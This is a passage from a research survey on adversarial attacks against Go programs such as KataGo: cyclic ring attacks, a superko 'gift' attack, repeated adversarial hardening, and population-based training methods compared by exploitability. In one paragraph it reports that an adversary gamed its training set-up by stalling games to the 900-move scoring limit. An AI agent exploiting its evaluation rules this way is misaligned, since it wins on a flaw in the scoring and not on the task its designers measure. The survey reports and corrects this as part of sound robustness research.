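The experiment shows that a Go program can have this weakness without convolutions, though convolutions may still make a difference. Tseng and colleagues leave open the possibility that a much deeper transformer or another design would solve the problem. The result is also compatible with Wu's broader idea. The transformer cannot pass counts between neighbouring points through convolutions, but it may have learned some other shortcut that also fails on rings.

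One of the professional games is further evidence that the network's design is not the only cause. Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional, beat the transformer after it went wrong in the "flying dagger", a complicated opening pattern in the corner. Earlier Go programs had the same weakness, and KataGo overcame it by training on positions that people constructed for the purpose. The transformer had not trained on those positions. It won the rematch, in which Li agreed to avoid the pattern.

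### A hybrid network

Combining convolutional and transformer layers seems to help. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) built ResTNet, which alternates groups of the two. They compared it to a purely convolutional network with the same number of blocks. For full-size Go, they trained both networks on one million games between strong amateurs, which took less computation than self-play.

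The researchers took an opening that already contained a ring from each of 24 games between the cyclic adversary and KataGo. Each network then played 720 games against the adversary, 30 from each opening.

| Test | Convolutional network | ResTNet |
|---|---|---|
| Games lost to the attack | 70.44% | 23.91% |
| Error in judging who would own the ring | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Ladders judged correctly | 59.15% | 80.01% |

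A ladder is a chase in which one player repeatedly threatens to capture a group as it extends diagonally across the board. Like a ring, it can depend on stones that are far apart.

Both networks trained on the same games, so the comparison is good evidence that design affects how badly a program misjudges rings. But ResTNet still judged them poorly. The error is the average squared difference between the network's prediction and the truth, where 1 means that Black will own a point and −1 means that White will. A network that always predicted 0, favouring neither player, would have an error of exactly 1. ResTNet did no better than that on average, while the convolutional network usually made confident predictions that were wrong.

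The 24% loss rate probably also understates ResTNet's weakness, because Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against it. The vision transformer lost only 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, but after further training the adversary won 78%.

A very different kind of program, a Go agent based on a language model, also has trouble with large groups. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) tests whether the agent can recognize moves that leave an enemy group with one liberty, which Go players call atari. The agent was less accurate with larger groups, perhaps because it had difficulty working out which stones were connected. The test did not involve rings, so it provides little evidence about the cyclic attack, but it is another case of a network without convolutions failing to keep track of a large group.

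### Too few rings in the training games

Wu also blames the training data. He estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of natural games. A notable case comes up in professional tournaments only every few years and usually makes the Go news. A shortcut that ignores rings would therefore be right more than 99.9% of the time. Even when a ring appears, the group is often alive for some other reason, so the shortcut still gives the right answer.

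Even so, a rate of 0.1% would mean as many as 57,000 games with rings in the 2022 network's training. This would be plenty if the network could learn a general rule from them. Wu thinks it doesn't learn one because rings come in an enormous number of tactical varieties. The ring may have a large eye, a small one or none. The stones inside may be alive, dead or undecided, and the ring may be racing against an outside group to see which runs out of liberties first. The ring may also contain another ring.

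Ordinary capturing races are just as varied, but self-play produces a great many of them. Wu thinks the network applies too little of what it learns from ordinary races to rings, so it makes mistakes even in cases that people find simple. On this view, an adversary could exploit many weaknesses but ends up using only one or two, so we can learn little about the cause from the particular shape it builds.

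Early results from KataGo's training support the idea that ring positions had been scarce in its self-play games. After about two months in which a few tenths of a percent of those games started from ring positions, its moves and evaluations in many of these positions had changed dramatically. Such a small addition could hardly have had this effect if rings had already been common in training. KataGo improved much more slowly on some kinds of ring than on others, as one would expect if the network had to learn them separately.

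Tseng and colleagues rule out convolutions as the sole explanation and conclude that self-play is a likely cause. A program that only faces opponents with its own strength and habits may explore too little, and can then learn a way of judging groups that works in its own games but fails on rings.

The convolutional network in the ResTNet experiment complicates this conclusion because it also misjudged rings badly, despite learning from human games rather than self-play. It was much weaker than KataGo's best networks, which explains its losses but less easily explains its confident errors about who owned the ring. Since rings are also rare in human games, these errors suggest that self-play causes the weakness by supplying few rings, and that other training games with few rings can cause it too.

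The scarcity of large rings cannot be the whole explanation, because human players also see few of them and have little trouble with them. A person who has learned what a liberty is can count the liberties of a shape they have never seen. The network needs many examples because what it learned instead of that concept does not extend to rings.

Wang and colleagues suggest a similar cause for the passing attack, since it produces games very unlike those KataGo had played against itself. They did not test this directly.

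### The gift and the superko rule

A later adversary found a weakness that has nothing to do with rings. It beats a KataGo network from December 2023 by getting it to give away two stones in a shape that Go players call "sending two, returning one":

1. KataGo has a single stone in the adversary's area and adds a second one next to it.
2. The adversary captures both stones by playing one of its own.
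3. KataGo would now like to capture that stone, but doing so would restore the board to exactly how it looked before step 1. The superko rule forbids this.

The adversary arranges the position so that the exchange revives one of its dead groups, and KataGo loses the game as a result. KataGo had trained under superko rules, and its network even receives an input that marks the moves those rules forbid.

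In an online discussion of *Beyond the Board*, an article about the attacks, one commenter suspected a horizon effect, in which the disaster lies too many moves ahead for the program to detect. Wu replied that the gift is a simple blind spot, only two or three moves deep, that affects both the policy head and the value head. He had found that the network's outputs in these positions stayed the same when he changed the superko rule, even though that rule decided the game.

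Wu's best guess is that the network has overgeneralized. The exact form of the superko rule almost never matters. Similar shapes appear fairly often in real games, but after a different order of moves that makes the recapture legal and the shape harmless. The network may have learned that the shape is safe without learning the rare exception.

His test establishes that the network ignores superko here, but the proposed reason, overgeneralization, remains a conjecture. It would explain why the network evaluates the gift as harmless, but not why KataGo makes it. Tseng and colleagues point out that the gift would not benefit KataGo even if the recapture were legal.

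### Why search fixes the gift sooner than the ring

Search can correct a network's mistake only by reaching positions that the network evaluates correctly. In the gift attack, those positions are two or three moves away. The search tries only legal moves, so after the capture it cannot play the forbidden recapture, and the loss soon becomes apparent.

When the program's stones form a ring, the network may continue to predict an easy win until the ring is almost captured. The search then assigns similar values to the move that saves the ring and a move elsewhere. The policy head may also give a low probability to the moves that matter, so the search rarely visits them.

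A simplified calculation shows how much the extra distance matters. Suppose that one visit in ten goes to the critical move at each step. A line of three moves then receives one visit in 1,000, while a line of eight moves receives one in 100 million. With 100,000 visits, the search would reach the end of the shorter line about 100 times and would almost certainly never reach the end of the longer one. A real search does better once its evaluations favor a line, but it must first search deep enough for them to do so.

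To measure the effect of search on rings, an expert on Wang's team found KataGo's last chance to win in each of ten games it had lost with 1,600 visits per move. The team then gave KataGo more visits in those positions and in six where the fatal mistake came only three moves before the capture.

| Visits | Winning move found, ten positions | Winning move found, six three-move traps |
|---|---|---|
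| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

The last of the three-move traps still fooled KataGo at one million visits but not at 2.5 million. These traps are about as short as the gift, yet some took hundreds of thousands of visits to solve, so the number of moves is only part of the explanation. But the team chose them from games KataGo had lost, so they are probably harder than typical three-move traps.

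The adversary also learned to set deeper traps. In 25 sampled wins by an earlier version against KataGo with 1,600 visits, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to avoid it. In 25 wins by the final version against KataGo with ten million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. Wang and colleagues then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with one million visits per move and let it search each one with a billion visits. KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

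The gift adversary works less well against search. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, an attacker must find a position where KataGo still offers the gift but searches the area too little to find what follows. This takes more precision as the number of visits rises, and human players find it difficult to learn.

### Mechanisms that remain conjecture

The evidence shows that the cyclic weakness can occur without convolutions, although they may make it worse. The explanation that best fits the experiments is that the networks learned a shortcut that works in nearly all their training games but fails on large rings. Wu's more specific proposal, that KataGo counts the same liberties or eyes several times, is still a conjecture.

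*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of how Leela Zero's network works, leaves open how the network counts liberties. Its discussion section suggests looking for eye-counting first. That mechanism should be easier to recognize, because a network only needs to count eyes up to two, while the number of liberties can take many values. If researchers found such a counter, they could check whether its total rises when they close a ring, and whether correcting the total also corrects the evaluation.

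By August 2026, KataGo's developers had released their own transformer-based networks, which make stronger tests of the network's design possible as well. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis company AI Sensei, reports much stronger play and fewer mistakes in complicated fights, but gives no results for rings.

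## Training Go programs against known attacks

If KataGo misjudges rings because its training games contain too few of them, an obvious remedy is to add more. KataGo's developers began doing this in December 2022, and Tseng and colleagues later used a more intensive method, training a copy of KataGo against one adversary after another. Both methods stopped the attacks they targeted, but new adversaries then beat both programs, usually by capturing a ring again.

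### What counts as robust

Almost every Go program has the maximum exploitability, so measuring exact exploitability cannot show whether training against known attacks works. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* gives three other definitions of robustness.

A program is human-robust if it never loses through a mistake that a person would have avoided. Tseng and colleagues define this precisely by imagining an all-knowing observer who can hand some of the program's moves to a person of ordinary skill. The program fails if the person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result, which in Go means turning a loss into a win.

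The observer chooses when the human takes over because a person who had to choose would need to predict the program's blunders. The word "intentionally" excludes beginners who save a game by accident, for instance by capturing stones that were already dead. The definition also applies only to a stated set of opponents. Otherwise no program could pass, since an opponent could play perfectly against the program but resign as soon as a human takes over.

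Training-compute robustness is the cost of the cheapest successful attack. For a victim with a fixed amount of search per move,

R(p) = the least compute that can train an adversary to win at least a fraction 1 − p of its games

where the adversary may use no more compute per move than the victim. A successful attack gives only an upper limit on R(p), because someone may find a cheaper one. Dividing R(p) by the cost of training the victim gives a relative figure. At the 50% level this figure cannot exceed 1, since an attacker could repeat the victim's training and win half the games. The definition assumes that attackers can query the victim's network but not copy it, because a free copy would also win half its games.

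Inference-compute robustness, which Tseng and colleagues call more speculative, is how fast a victim's results against an adversary improve as the victim searches more. They compare this with how fast the victim improves against a copy of itself that stays at 512 visits per move. If the victim needs more search to overcome the adversary than the copy, extra search corrects the weakness unusually slowly.

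None of the tested programs is human-robust. An amateur could stop the ring attacks almost every time by capturing the stones inside the ring before the adversary captures the ring. The gift attack is even easier to avoid, since the player only has to keep the two stones. The other two definitions are matters of degree, so they are more useful for comparing programs.

### KataGo's training on ring positions

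At first, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from hand-written positions that imitated the original cyclic adversary's strategy. KataGo played both sides as usual, so it could learn from what happened to the ring of stones. Go players online then found other rings that KataGo misjudged. As the developers added positions with these rings, the share of games that started from such positions grew to a few tenths of a percent.

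KataGo already used this technique for other rare situations. According to Tseng and colleagues, about 14% of its self-play games start from custom positions, including difficult opening patterns.

The original adversary's win rate fell sharply only after several hundred million training steps, but its attack eventually stopped working. The table shows how the hardened networks fared against newer adversaries, with the 2022 network for comparison. Every adversary used 600 visits per move.

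| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Won by adversary | Adversary's training compute as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before hardening | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | "Continuous" cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | "Continuous" cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
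| May 2024 | "Big" cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | "Big" cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The compute shares include the training of any earlier adversary that the new one started from. The original adversary's share is 10% here rather than 14% because we use Tseng and colleagues' estimate of 21,681 V100 GPU-days for training the 2022 network, instead of the minimum of 15,881 given by Wang and colleagues.

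The May 2023 network had trained on ring positions for five months. Wang and colleagues retrained their cyclic adversary against it, and the adversary won nearly half the games at 4,096 visits, so this training had helped but had not removed the weakness.

To look for other weaknesses, Tseng and colleagues took an early version of the original adversary, from before it discovered rings, and trained it against the December 2023 network. This produced the gift attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones and the superko rule forbids the recapture it needs. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, well above the 64 visits at which that network becomes superhuman. But it fails against KataGo with a lot of search and against many other KataGo networks. Wu found that older networks misjudged the same positions, so the adversary had probably learned to set up the gift against only one network.

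Training the gift adversary took 1,697 GPU-days, partly because it exploited the training set-up. Any game that reached 900 moves ended there, and the program scored the board as it stood. The adversary learned to prolong games to this limit with ko fights, perhaps in positions it would have lost if play had continued. At one point 59% of its training games ended this way. Counting these games as losses reduced the figure to 22%, and penalizing them more than any normal loss reduced it to zero.

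The "continuous" adversary is named for its training schedule. It started from the May 2023 adversary and trained against KataGo networks released between August and December, moving to newer ones as they appeared. It almost always built the same shape inside the ring. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's training had left fewer shapes that worked reliably against it.

In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from both of these attacks to its training. By May, the continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 games against KataGo at 512 visits. KataGo learned these defences faster than it had learned the first one.

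Finding a replacement, the "big" adversary, took only 293 GPU-days. It also started from the adversary of May 2023, and it captures a longer and larger ring. It won 56% of games against the May 2024 network when that network used 65,536 visits, although it had never trained against more than 1,024. Its results were still improving when Tseng and colleagues stopped training because games against a victim with that much search took too much compute.

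The big adversary also did better than the continuous adversary against the December network, winning 35% of games at 65,536 visits compared with 27%, so its higher win rates do not mean KataGo had become easier to exploit since December. The continuous adversary had probably settled on a shape that was hard to improve.

An attacker who already has a cyclic adversary can update it with relatively little compute. Retraining the original adversary to produce the big adversary, by way of the May 2023 version, took 1,448 GPU-days. Training KataGo from its last unhardened network to the May 2024 network took 18,412 GPU-days. Most of that went into improving KataGo's ordinary play, so the comparison exaggerates how much compute the defence took.

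### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers had added only a small number of ring positions, and only after someone had found them. Tseng and colleagues wanted to know whether a program would become robust if it faced a new attack each time it learned to stop the last one. They were also willing to give up more of its ordinary strength. They started with the 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary, and repeated two steps nine times:

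1. The program trains until its win rate against a frozen copy of the latest adversary stops rising. It plays 18% of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself.
2. The adversary trains against a frozen copy of the improved program. It stops when it wins most games at a chosen number of visits, or when it has used up its compute budget.

In games against the adversary, the program learns only from its own moves, while in self-play it learns from both sides' moves. The games against the adversary, 18% of the total, therefore supply only about 10% of the data for learning which moves to play. In preliminary tests, raising that share to 20% or more often made the program much weaker. At 5% or less, the program was slower to learn how to beat the adversary.

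Each defence worked against the adversary it targeted. With 256 visits per move, the program soon won more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary. It rarely won every game, even though the adversary played Go badly, and it remained vulnerable when it searched very little.

The program also kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds. Its training data still included games from all those rounds, which probably kept it from forgetting its earlier defences. Fictitious play has a similar safeguard. The adversaries could also beat all the earlier versions of the program, so the two sides were not just cycling through the same strategies.

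But each adversary found a new variation of the ring that worked. The first round's adversary put a small living group inside the ring, and the second used a very large one. Later adversaries used groups with one or more kos, and the ninth used a small diamond shape. A person could defend against all of these variations in the same way, but learning to handle one gave the program little protection against the next.

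To test the final program, Tseng and colleagues used the ninth adversary, which the program had never faced in training. They also trained two other adversaries against the final program alone, without using the versions from earlier rounds.

| Attack on the final program | Program's visits per move | Won by adversary | Adversary's training compute as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
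| Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| "Atari" adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| "Atari" adversary | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| "Stall" adversary | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| "Stall" adversary | 4,096 | 5% | 9% |

The 28,296 GPU-days of compute listed for the program in this table include KataGo's original training, the nine rounds of defence and all the adversaries used in them.

The atari adversary started from the same early version of the original adversary as the gift attack, and it also learned to get the program to form a ring. It leaves many of its own stones in atari, one move from capture, and gets the program to include bamboo joints in the ring. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones with a one-point gap between them. It is normally a strong connection, because if the opponent plays on one of the two points in the gap, the owner can play on the other.

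At the end, the adversary threatens to cut one of these joints, and the program defends it. The defending move, normally sensible, fills a liberty that the ring needs, and the adversary captures the whole ring on its next move. The program could have saved the ring by capturing one of the many stones in atari.

The stall adversary passes for the first few moves before it sets up its ring. It started from the finished cyclic adversary and needed only 211 more GPU-days of training. When the adversary passes as Black, the program could win immediately by passing too, since White receives extra points, but a KataGo setting prevents this. With that setting off, the attack no longer works when the adversary plays Black. Tseng and colleagues think an adversary trained with the setting off would probably have found some other ring attack.

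### Why finding attacks was the bottleneck

Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the program to resist them.

| Round | Defence (GPU-days) | Attack (GPU-days) | Most visits the adversary trained against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
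| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 | |

The defending program has the easier task. It is already a strong player, its opponent repeats one kind of attack, and it learns what to avoid from the games it loses. The adversary has to find a trap that still works against a program that has just learned to beat it, and at first the adversary wins too few games to learn much.

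The fourth round shows how slow this can be. The adversary first trained against an intermediate version of the program. When it moved on to the finished version with 64 visits per move, it won only 3% of its games, and more training against the intermediate version raised this to 5%. It progressed better once it trained against the finished version with four visits per move. Tseng and colleagues estimate that starting with that opponent would have saved about 420 GPU-days.

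Training an adversary takes more computation when the victim searches more, because doubling the victim's visits roughly doubles the computation needed for each of its moves. From the fifth round to the eighth, no adversary got beyond 64 victim visits before its training ended. Three of those four adversaries performed poorly once the victim used 16 or more visits. The victim trained against each of these weak adversaries in the following round, which may have taught it little. The experiment therefore contained fewer serious attacks than its nine rounds suggest.

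The ninth adversary could beat every earlier version of the program, even at 4,096 visits. So the program had not become robust during the slow rounds, and the adversaries in those rounds had failed to find its weaknesses.

The same problem makes the atari and stall results hard to interpret. Both adversaries had stopped improving, and neither won more than 5% of games at 4,096 visits. But the original cyclic adversary had also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against KataGo with search. More training might or might not have led to a similar jump.

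It is also unclear why some attacks keep working when the victim searches more. The ninth adversary trained against at most 512 visits but still won 42% of games at 65,536, while the atari and stall adversaries also trained against up to 512 visits but failed at 4,096. The ninth adversary used more compute, which may be the reason. Or an adversary's starting point may commit it to a style of attack. The gift and atari adversaries both began from the early version of the original adversary, and neither works against a lot of search. The stall adversary does not fit this pattern, because it began from the finished version, which had already beaten KataGo at high visits.

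Tseng and colleagues suggest that a Go program might become fully robust if it trained against enough different attacks, which would require a much more efficient way of finding them. Alternatively, a new training method might help the program learn more from each attack. They also mention population methods, which train against many strategies at once, and defences that keep updating the program while an attacker learns to beat it.

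### What the defences achieved

Neither defence made its program as robust as a human player. KataGo had trained on ring positions for more than a year, and the program in the nine-round experiment had played thousands of games against opponents that kept making rings, but both still lost rings that an amateur would have saved. The new attacks usually only had to change the size of the ring or the group inside it. The networks did not learn a general rule from these examples for judging whether a ring is safe.

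How much this training raises the compute needed for an attack depends on how much the program searches. The nine-round experiment gives the cleaner comparison because its program started from the same 2022 network that the original adversary had beaten. With little search, the hardened program took no more compute to exploit. The atari adversary won more than 60% of games at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days, less than the original adversary had needed to learn to exploit the unhardened network.

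With 4,096 visits, the hardened program was much harder to beat than the 2022 network. The original adversary had taken 2,223 GPU-days to reach a 97% win rate against the 2022 network. Against the hardened program, the two adversaries trained outside the nine rounds almost always lost, and the ninth adversary won 59% of its games after a total of 7,337 GPU-days. That total includes all nine rounds of attack, some of them inefficient, so a more direct route to the same result might take much less compute. Still, the results show that the 2022 attack method no longer won reliably with a similar amount of compute.

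More search helps both KataGo and the nine-round program, but less than it should. The gift and atari attacks quickly become less effective as the victim searches more. However, the victims needed more search to beat the strongest ring adversaries than to beat a copy of themselves with 512 visits, even though those adversaries are much weaker players than the copy. Search is therefore slow to correct the mistake these adversaries exploit.

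Training on the ring positions clearly stopped specific attacks, but it is harder to tell how much it contributed to KataGo's resistance to new ones. The newer network did do better with less search. The 2022 network lost 72% of its games to the original adversary even with ten million visits, while the May 2024 network lost 56% to the big adversary with only 65,536. But the newer network also has a better design and far more ordinary training, and the big adversary was still improving.

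Hardening may also weaken a program in ordinary play. The final program of the nine-round experiment lost 66% of its games against the 2022 network it started from, with both using 4,096 visits. That is a deficit of about 115 Elo points, which would still leave it far stronger than any human. Changes other than the games against adversaries may have contributed. To keep the experiment simple, Tseng and colleagues trained the program on a single set of rules and switched off several features of KataGo's usual self-play.

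This kind of training works against a known attack and takes little compute, but it is much less effective against an attacker who can keep training. The nine-round experiment added an opponent that looks for the program's mistakes, which ordinary self-play lacks, and attacks using rings still beat the program. But the adversaries took a lot of compute to train and were often weak, so the experiment does not show what would happen after hundreds of rounds with better ones.

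### KataGo in 2026

KataGo's developers have continued to correct its blind spots. In an undated Go Magic interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to misjudge. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because rings vary so much that hand-made examples will always miss some configuration on which the network fails.

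Wu's account is consistent with the experiments. A program can judge nearly all the ring positions in a test correctly and still lose most of its games to an adversary, because the adversary steers each game towards the positions the program misjudges.

The corrections do not automatically reach everyone who uses KataGo. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page describes networks from outside the main training run. Contributors fine-tuned one of them privately in late 2024 and released it in April 2025. In normal games it was about as strong as the official networks of the time, or slightly stronger, but it may lack later fixes for particular blind spots. Another, from September 2025, appears to have been tuned for matches against superhuman opponents and may play badly when it is behind or in unfamiliar situations. A user who chose networks by their results in ordinary matches would not notice either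 problem.

The main run began in November 2020 and was still active in July 2026, when it had produced about 95 million self-play games, according to KataGo's training website. In April 2026 it began generating some of those games with a new, larger network trained by the contributor hzy and the company ZhiziGo. Another network from the same series was the run's strongest reliably rated one in July. The transformer-based networks followed that summer, and AI Sensei soon switched its analysis service to the strongest of them.

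The attacks described above do not show how robust these networks are. The most recent network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024 and was not the strongest available even then. The KataGo project had just begun to release larger networks, but the researchers would have had to change their modified version of the software to run them.

The new design seems unlikely to solve the problem by itself. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained also lost to ring attacks. It became vulnerable early in self-play training and stayed vulnerable as it grew stronger. KataGo's transformers are much stronger, though, and benefit from years of added ring positions, so the earlier result may not apply to them. Finding out would require training an adversary against the new networks, because KataGo's published ratings come only from games between its own networks.

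## Training methods meant to lower exploitability

The nine-round experiment in Go added adversaries after the program had finished learning from self-play. Other methods try to prevent exploitable weaknesses from the start. Population methods train a program against a variety of opponents, on the assumption that it learns too little from playing only its current self. Regularized learning keeps the single opponent but changes the learning rule so that the two sides stop cycling through counters to each other's strategies.

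The most direct test of either idea is to freeze the finished program and train a new adversary against it. Researchers have done this mostly in small games and with fairly weak programs. The evidence for the strongest programs is mainly match results.

### Leagues with exploiters

The simplest population method, fictitious self-play, saves earlier versions of a program and picks training opponents from them at random. AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II, learned in a more elaborate population called a league. The Princeton dissertation of Ding (2026), *Reinforcement Learning*, describes three kinds of program in a league:

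- Main agents, the programs the developers want to keep, train against themselves and against saved versions of every program in the league.
- Main exploiters train only to beat the main agents.
- League exploiters train against all the saved programs, looking for weaknesses that many of them share.

A main exploiter trains to beat a particular opponent, much like the adversaries that beat KataGo, but its opponent, the main agent, keeps learning. When the exploiter finds a weakness, the main agent starts losing to it and learns a defence. The league also saves a copy of the exploiter, so the main agent keeps facing the old attack and is less likely to forget the defence.

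AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, a rank among human players. That rank doesn't measure how the program would fare against a new exploiter that had unlimited practice against a frozen copy.

### Policy-space response oracles

Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, in 2017. The method builds a population for each player by repeating four steps:

1. Play each strategy in one population against each strategy in the other, and record the average results in a table.
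2. Treat the table as a small game in which each player picks one strategy from their population, and compute its equilibrium. This gives each player a mixture, meaning a probability of using each strategy for a whole game.
3. Train a best response to the opponent's mixture.
4. Add the best response to the population.

Rock-paper-scissors shows why this is attractive. Suppose both players start with only rock.

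| Population | Equilibrium of the table | Exploitability in the full game | Best response to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | 1 | Paper |
| Rock, paper | Always paper | 1 | Scissors |
| Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | 0 | None needed |

PSRO solves the game exactly after adding two strategies, while fictitious play takes thousands of rounds to get close. But the mixture in the second row of the table is as exploitable as the one in the first. PSRO's mixture is safe only against strategies already in the population, so a run that stops too early may end up no less exploitable than when it started.

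In a large game, the population may need many strategies, and each one takes a full training run. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) give this as a reason to doubt that PSRO scales. They cite a 2024 proof by Brian Hu Zhang and Tuomas Sandholm of exponential lower bounds for double oracle, the algorithm on which PSRO is based, which uses exact best responses. PSRO's trained responses are only approximately best, so training may also miss a strategy that exploits the mixture.

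### New exploiters in Street Fighter

The most direct comparison of leagues and PSRO comes from *FightLadder* (2024), a set of test environments built on fighting games. Ding's dissertation reprints the experiments. Programs played Street Fighter II from the screen image, and both players used the character Ryu. The population methods all started from a network that had already trained against the game's hardest built-in opponent.

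The researchers froze the highest-rated program from each method and trained a new exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving. They repeated this with three random seeds. The table gives results for programs playing on the left and right of the screen. In independent learning, each side trains against the latest version of the other, as in plain self-play. The two-timescale version slows one side's learning.

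| Training method | Training steps, millions | Elo rating | Won by new exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | 46 / 46 | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| Two-timescale learning | 51 / 46 | 1,080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 647 / 630 | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |
| Starting network | – | – | 99% / 99% |

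The left-hand league program was rated 600 points above the independent learner, so it would normally win about 97% of their games. But the new exploiter won 94% of games against the league program and 96% against the independent learner. Averaged over both sides, the exploiter won between 92% and 94% of games against each of independent learning, PSRO and the league, and the individual figures had margins of error of up to five points. Training with populations made the programs much stronger in ordinary matches but hardly any harder to exploit.

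Ding concludes that training against other learners helps, since the starting network lost to its exploiters 99% of the time. The benefit was real but small, and plain independent learning helped about as much as the population methods did.

The league's internal results would have given a better impression. At one stage of training, the main agent on the left was beating every opponent on the right, including the exploiters that had trained to find its weaknesses, except the current main agent. The nine-round Go program also beat nearly all the adversaries it had met in training but then lost to new ones.

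However, these programs were weak. Most of the top-rated ones could lose to the game's built-in opponent, and human testers beat them fairly consistently by defending and kicking low at the right moment. Win rates this close to 100% also make differences between methods hard to see. For example, the league program might have taken longer to exploit, but the comparison includes only the exploiters' final win rates.

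### What a larger population costs

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, measured how long an attack takes. They trained one defender against a population of n opponents that differ only in their random starting parameters. Training alternates between improving the opponents against a frozen defender and improving the defender against all the frozen opponents. The defender and each opponent train for 25 million steps, and a new adversary then has up to 50 million steps to beat the frozen defender.

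In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam of light. Adversaries needed fewer than 15 million steps of training on average to start beating a program trained by self-play, although some of these programs were much harder to attack than others. Adversaries needed more training as the number of opponents the defender had trained against rose from 20 to 80. At 80, they needed almost twice as much as they did against programs trained by self-play.

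The defence required a great deal of training because every opponent trained for as long as the defender. With 80 opponents, the total was 81 × 25 million steps, or about two billion. The population made the attack harder in absolute terms, but the attack took a much smaller share of the steps used to train the defence. The adversaries overtook the defender on average within 50 million steps, at most 2.5% of the total, whereas the attack on plain self-play took up to 60% as many steps as the victim's training.

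Longer attacks also complicate the comparison. Adversaries facing the population-trained defenders kept improving, while those facing self-play programs got worse on average after about 20 million steps. Czempin and Gleave suspect that adversary training was less stable against self-play programs. If so, the later results reflect that instability more than any difference in the defenders' weaknesses.

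The defence worked better in their other game, Simple Push. One player knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and the other has to work it out by watching. The standard attack failed in the original game, so Czempin and Gleave added a channel that let each player send any of 50 meaningless signals to the other. The best strategy is to ignore the signals, but self-play programs hadn't learned to, and adversaries could confuse them. Training against two opponents removed most of this weakness. An adversary with as much training as the defender did no better than an ordinary opponent, and one with twice as much did only slightly better. Adding more opponents brought no clear further benefit.

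Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed depends more on how many broad strategies a game allows than on how many positions it has. Simple Push has only a few such strategies. The ring attacks in Go came in many variations, so Go might require a large population of opponents.

### Regularized learning and DeepNash

In regularized learning, the program plays against its current self but is penalized for moving too far from a reference strategy. DeepMind trained DeepNash, its 2022 program for the board game Stratego, this way. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different strengths and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's type usually stays hidden until it fights another piece.

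*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) calls the method regularized Nash dynamics, or R-NaD, which repeats three steps.

First, it changes the rewards. If the player chooses action a and the opponent chooses b, the player's reward becomes

r − η log[π(a) / ρ(a)] + η log[π′(b) / ρ′(b)]

where r is the ordinary reward, π and π′ are the two players' current probabilities for those actions, ρ and ρ′ are their reference probabilities, and η sets the strength of the penalty. A player therefore pays for choosing an action more often than the reference strategy does, and the opponent receives the payment, so the game remains zero-sum.

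Next, both players learn by self-play in the changed game, making an action more likely when it earns more than their average. Without the penalty, they could circle the equilibrium for ever. With it, they provably settle at a single point, where each action's probability is proportional to

ρ(a) × exp[q(a) / η]

and q(a) is the action's average ordinary reward against the opponent's strategy.

That point is not yet an equilibrium of the real game, because it is still biased toward the reference strategies. The last step therefore makes the new strategies the reference, and the process repeats.

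Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, in which each player shows heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. At equilibrium, both players choose heads half the time. Perolat and colleagues start with reference strategies that almost always choose heads, set η to 0.2, and give the strategies reached in the first round. Solving the formula again for the next two rounds gives the rest of the table.

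| Round | Matcher's chance of heads | Opponent's chance of heads | Matcher's exploitability | Opponent's exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting references | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The latest strategies themselves approach the equilibrium, so they do not have to be averaged over all of training, as they are in fictitious play. This suits neural networks, because averaging the strategies of thousands of saved networks is awkward.

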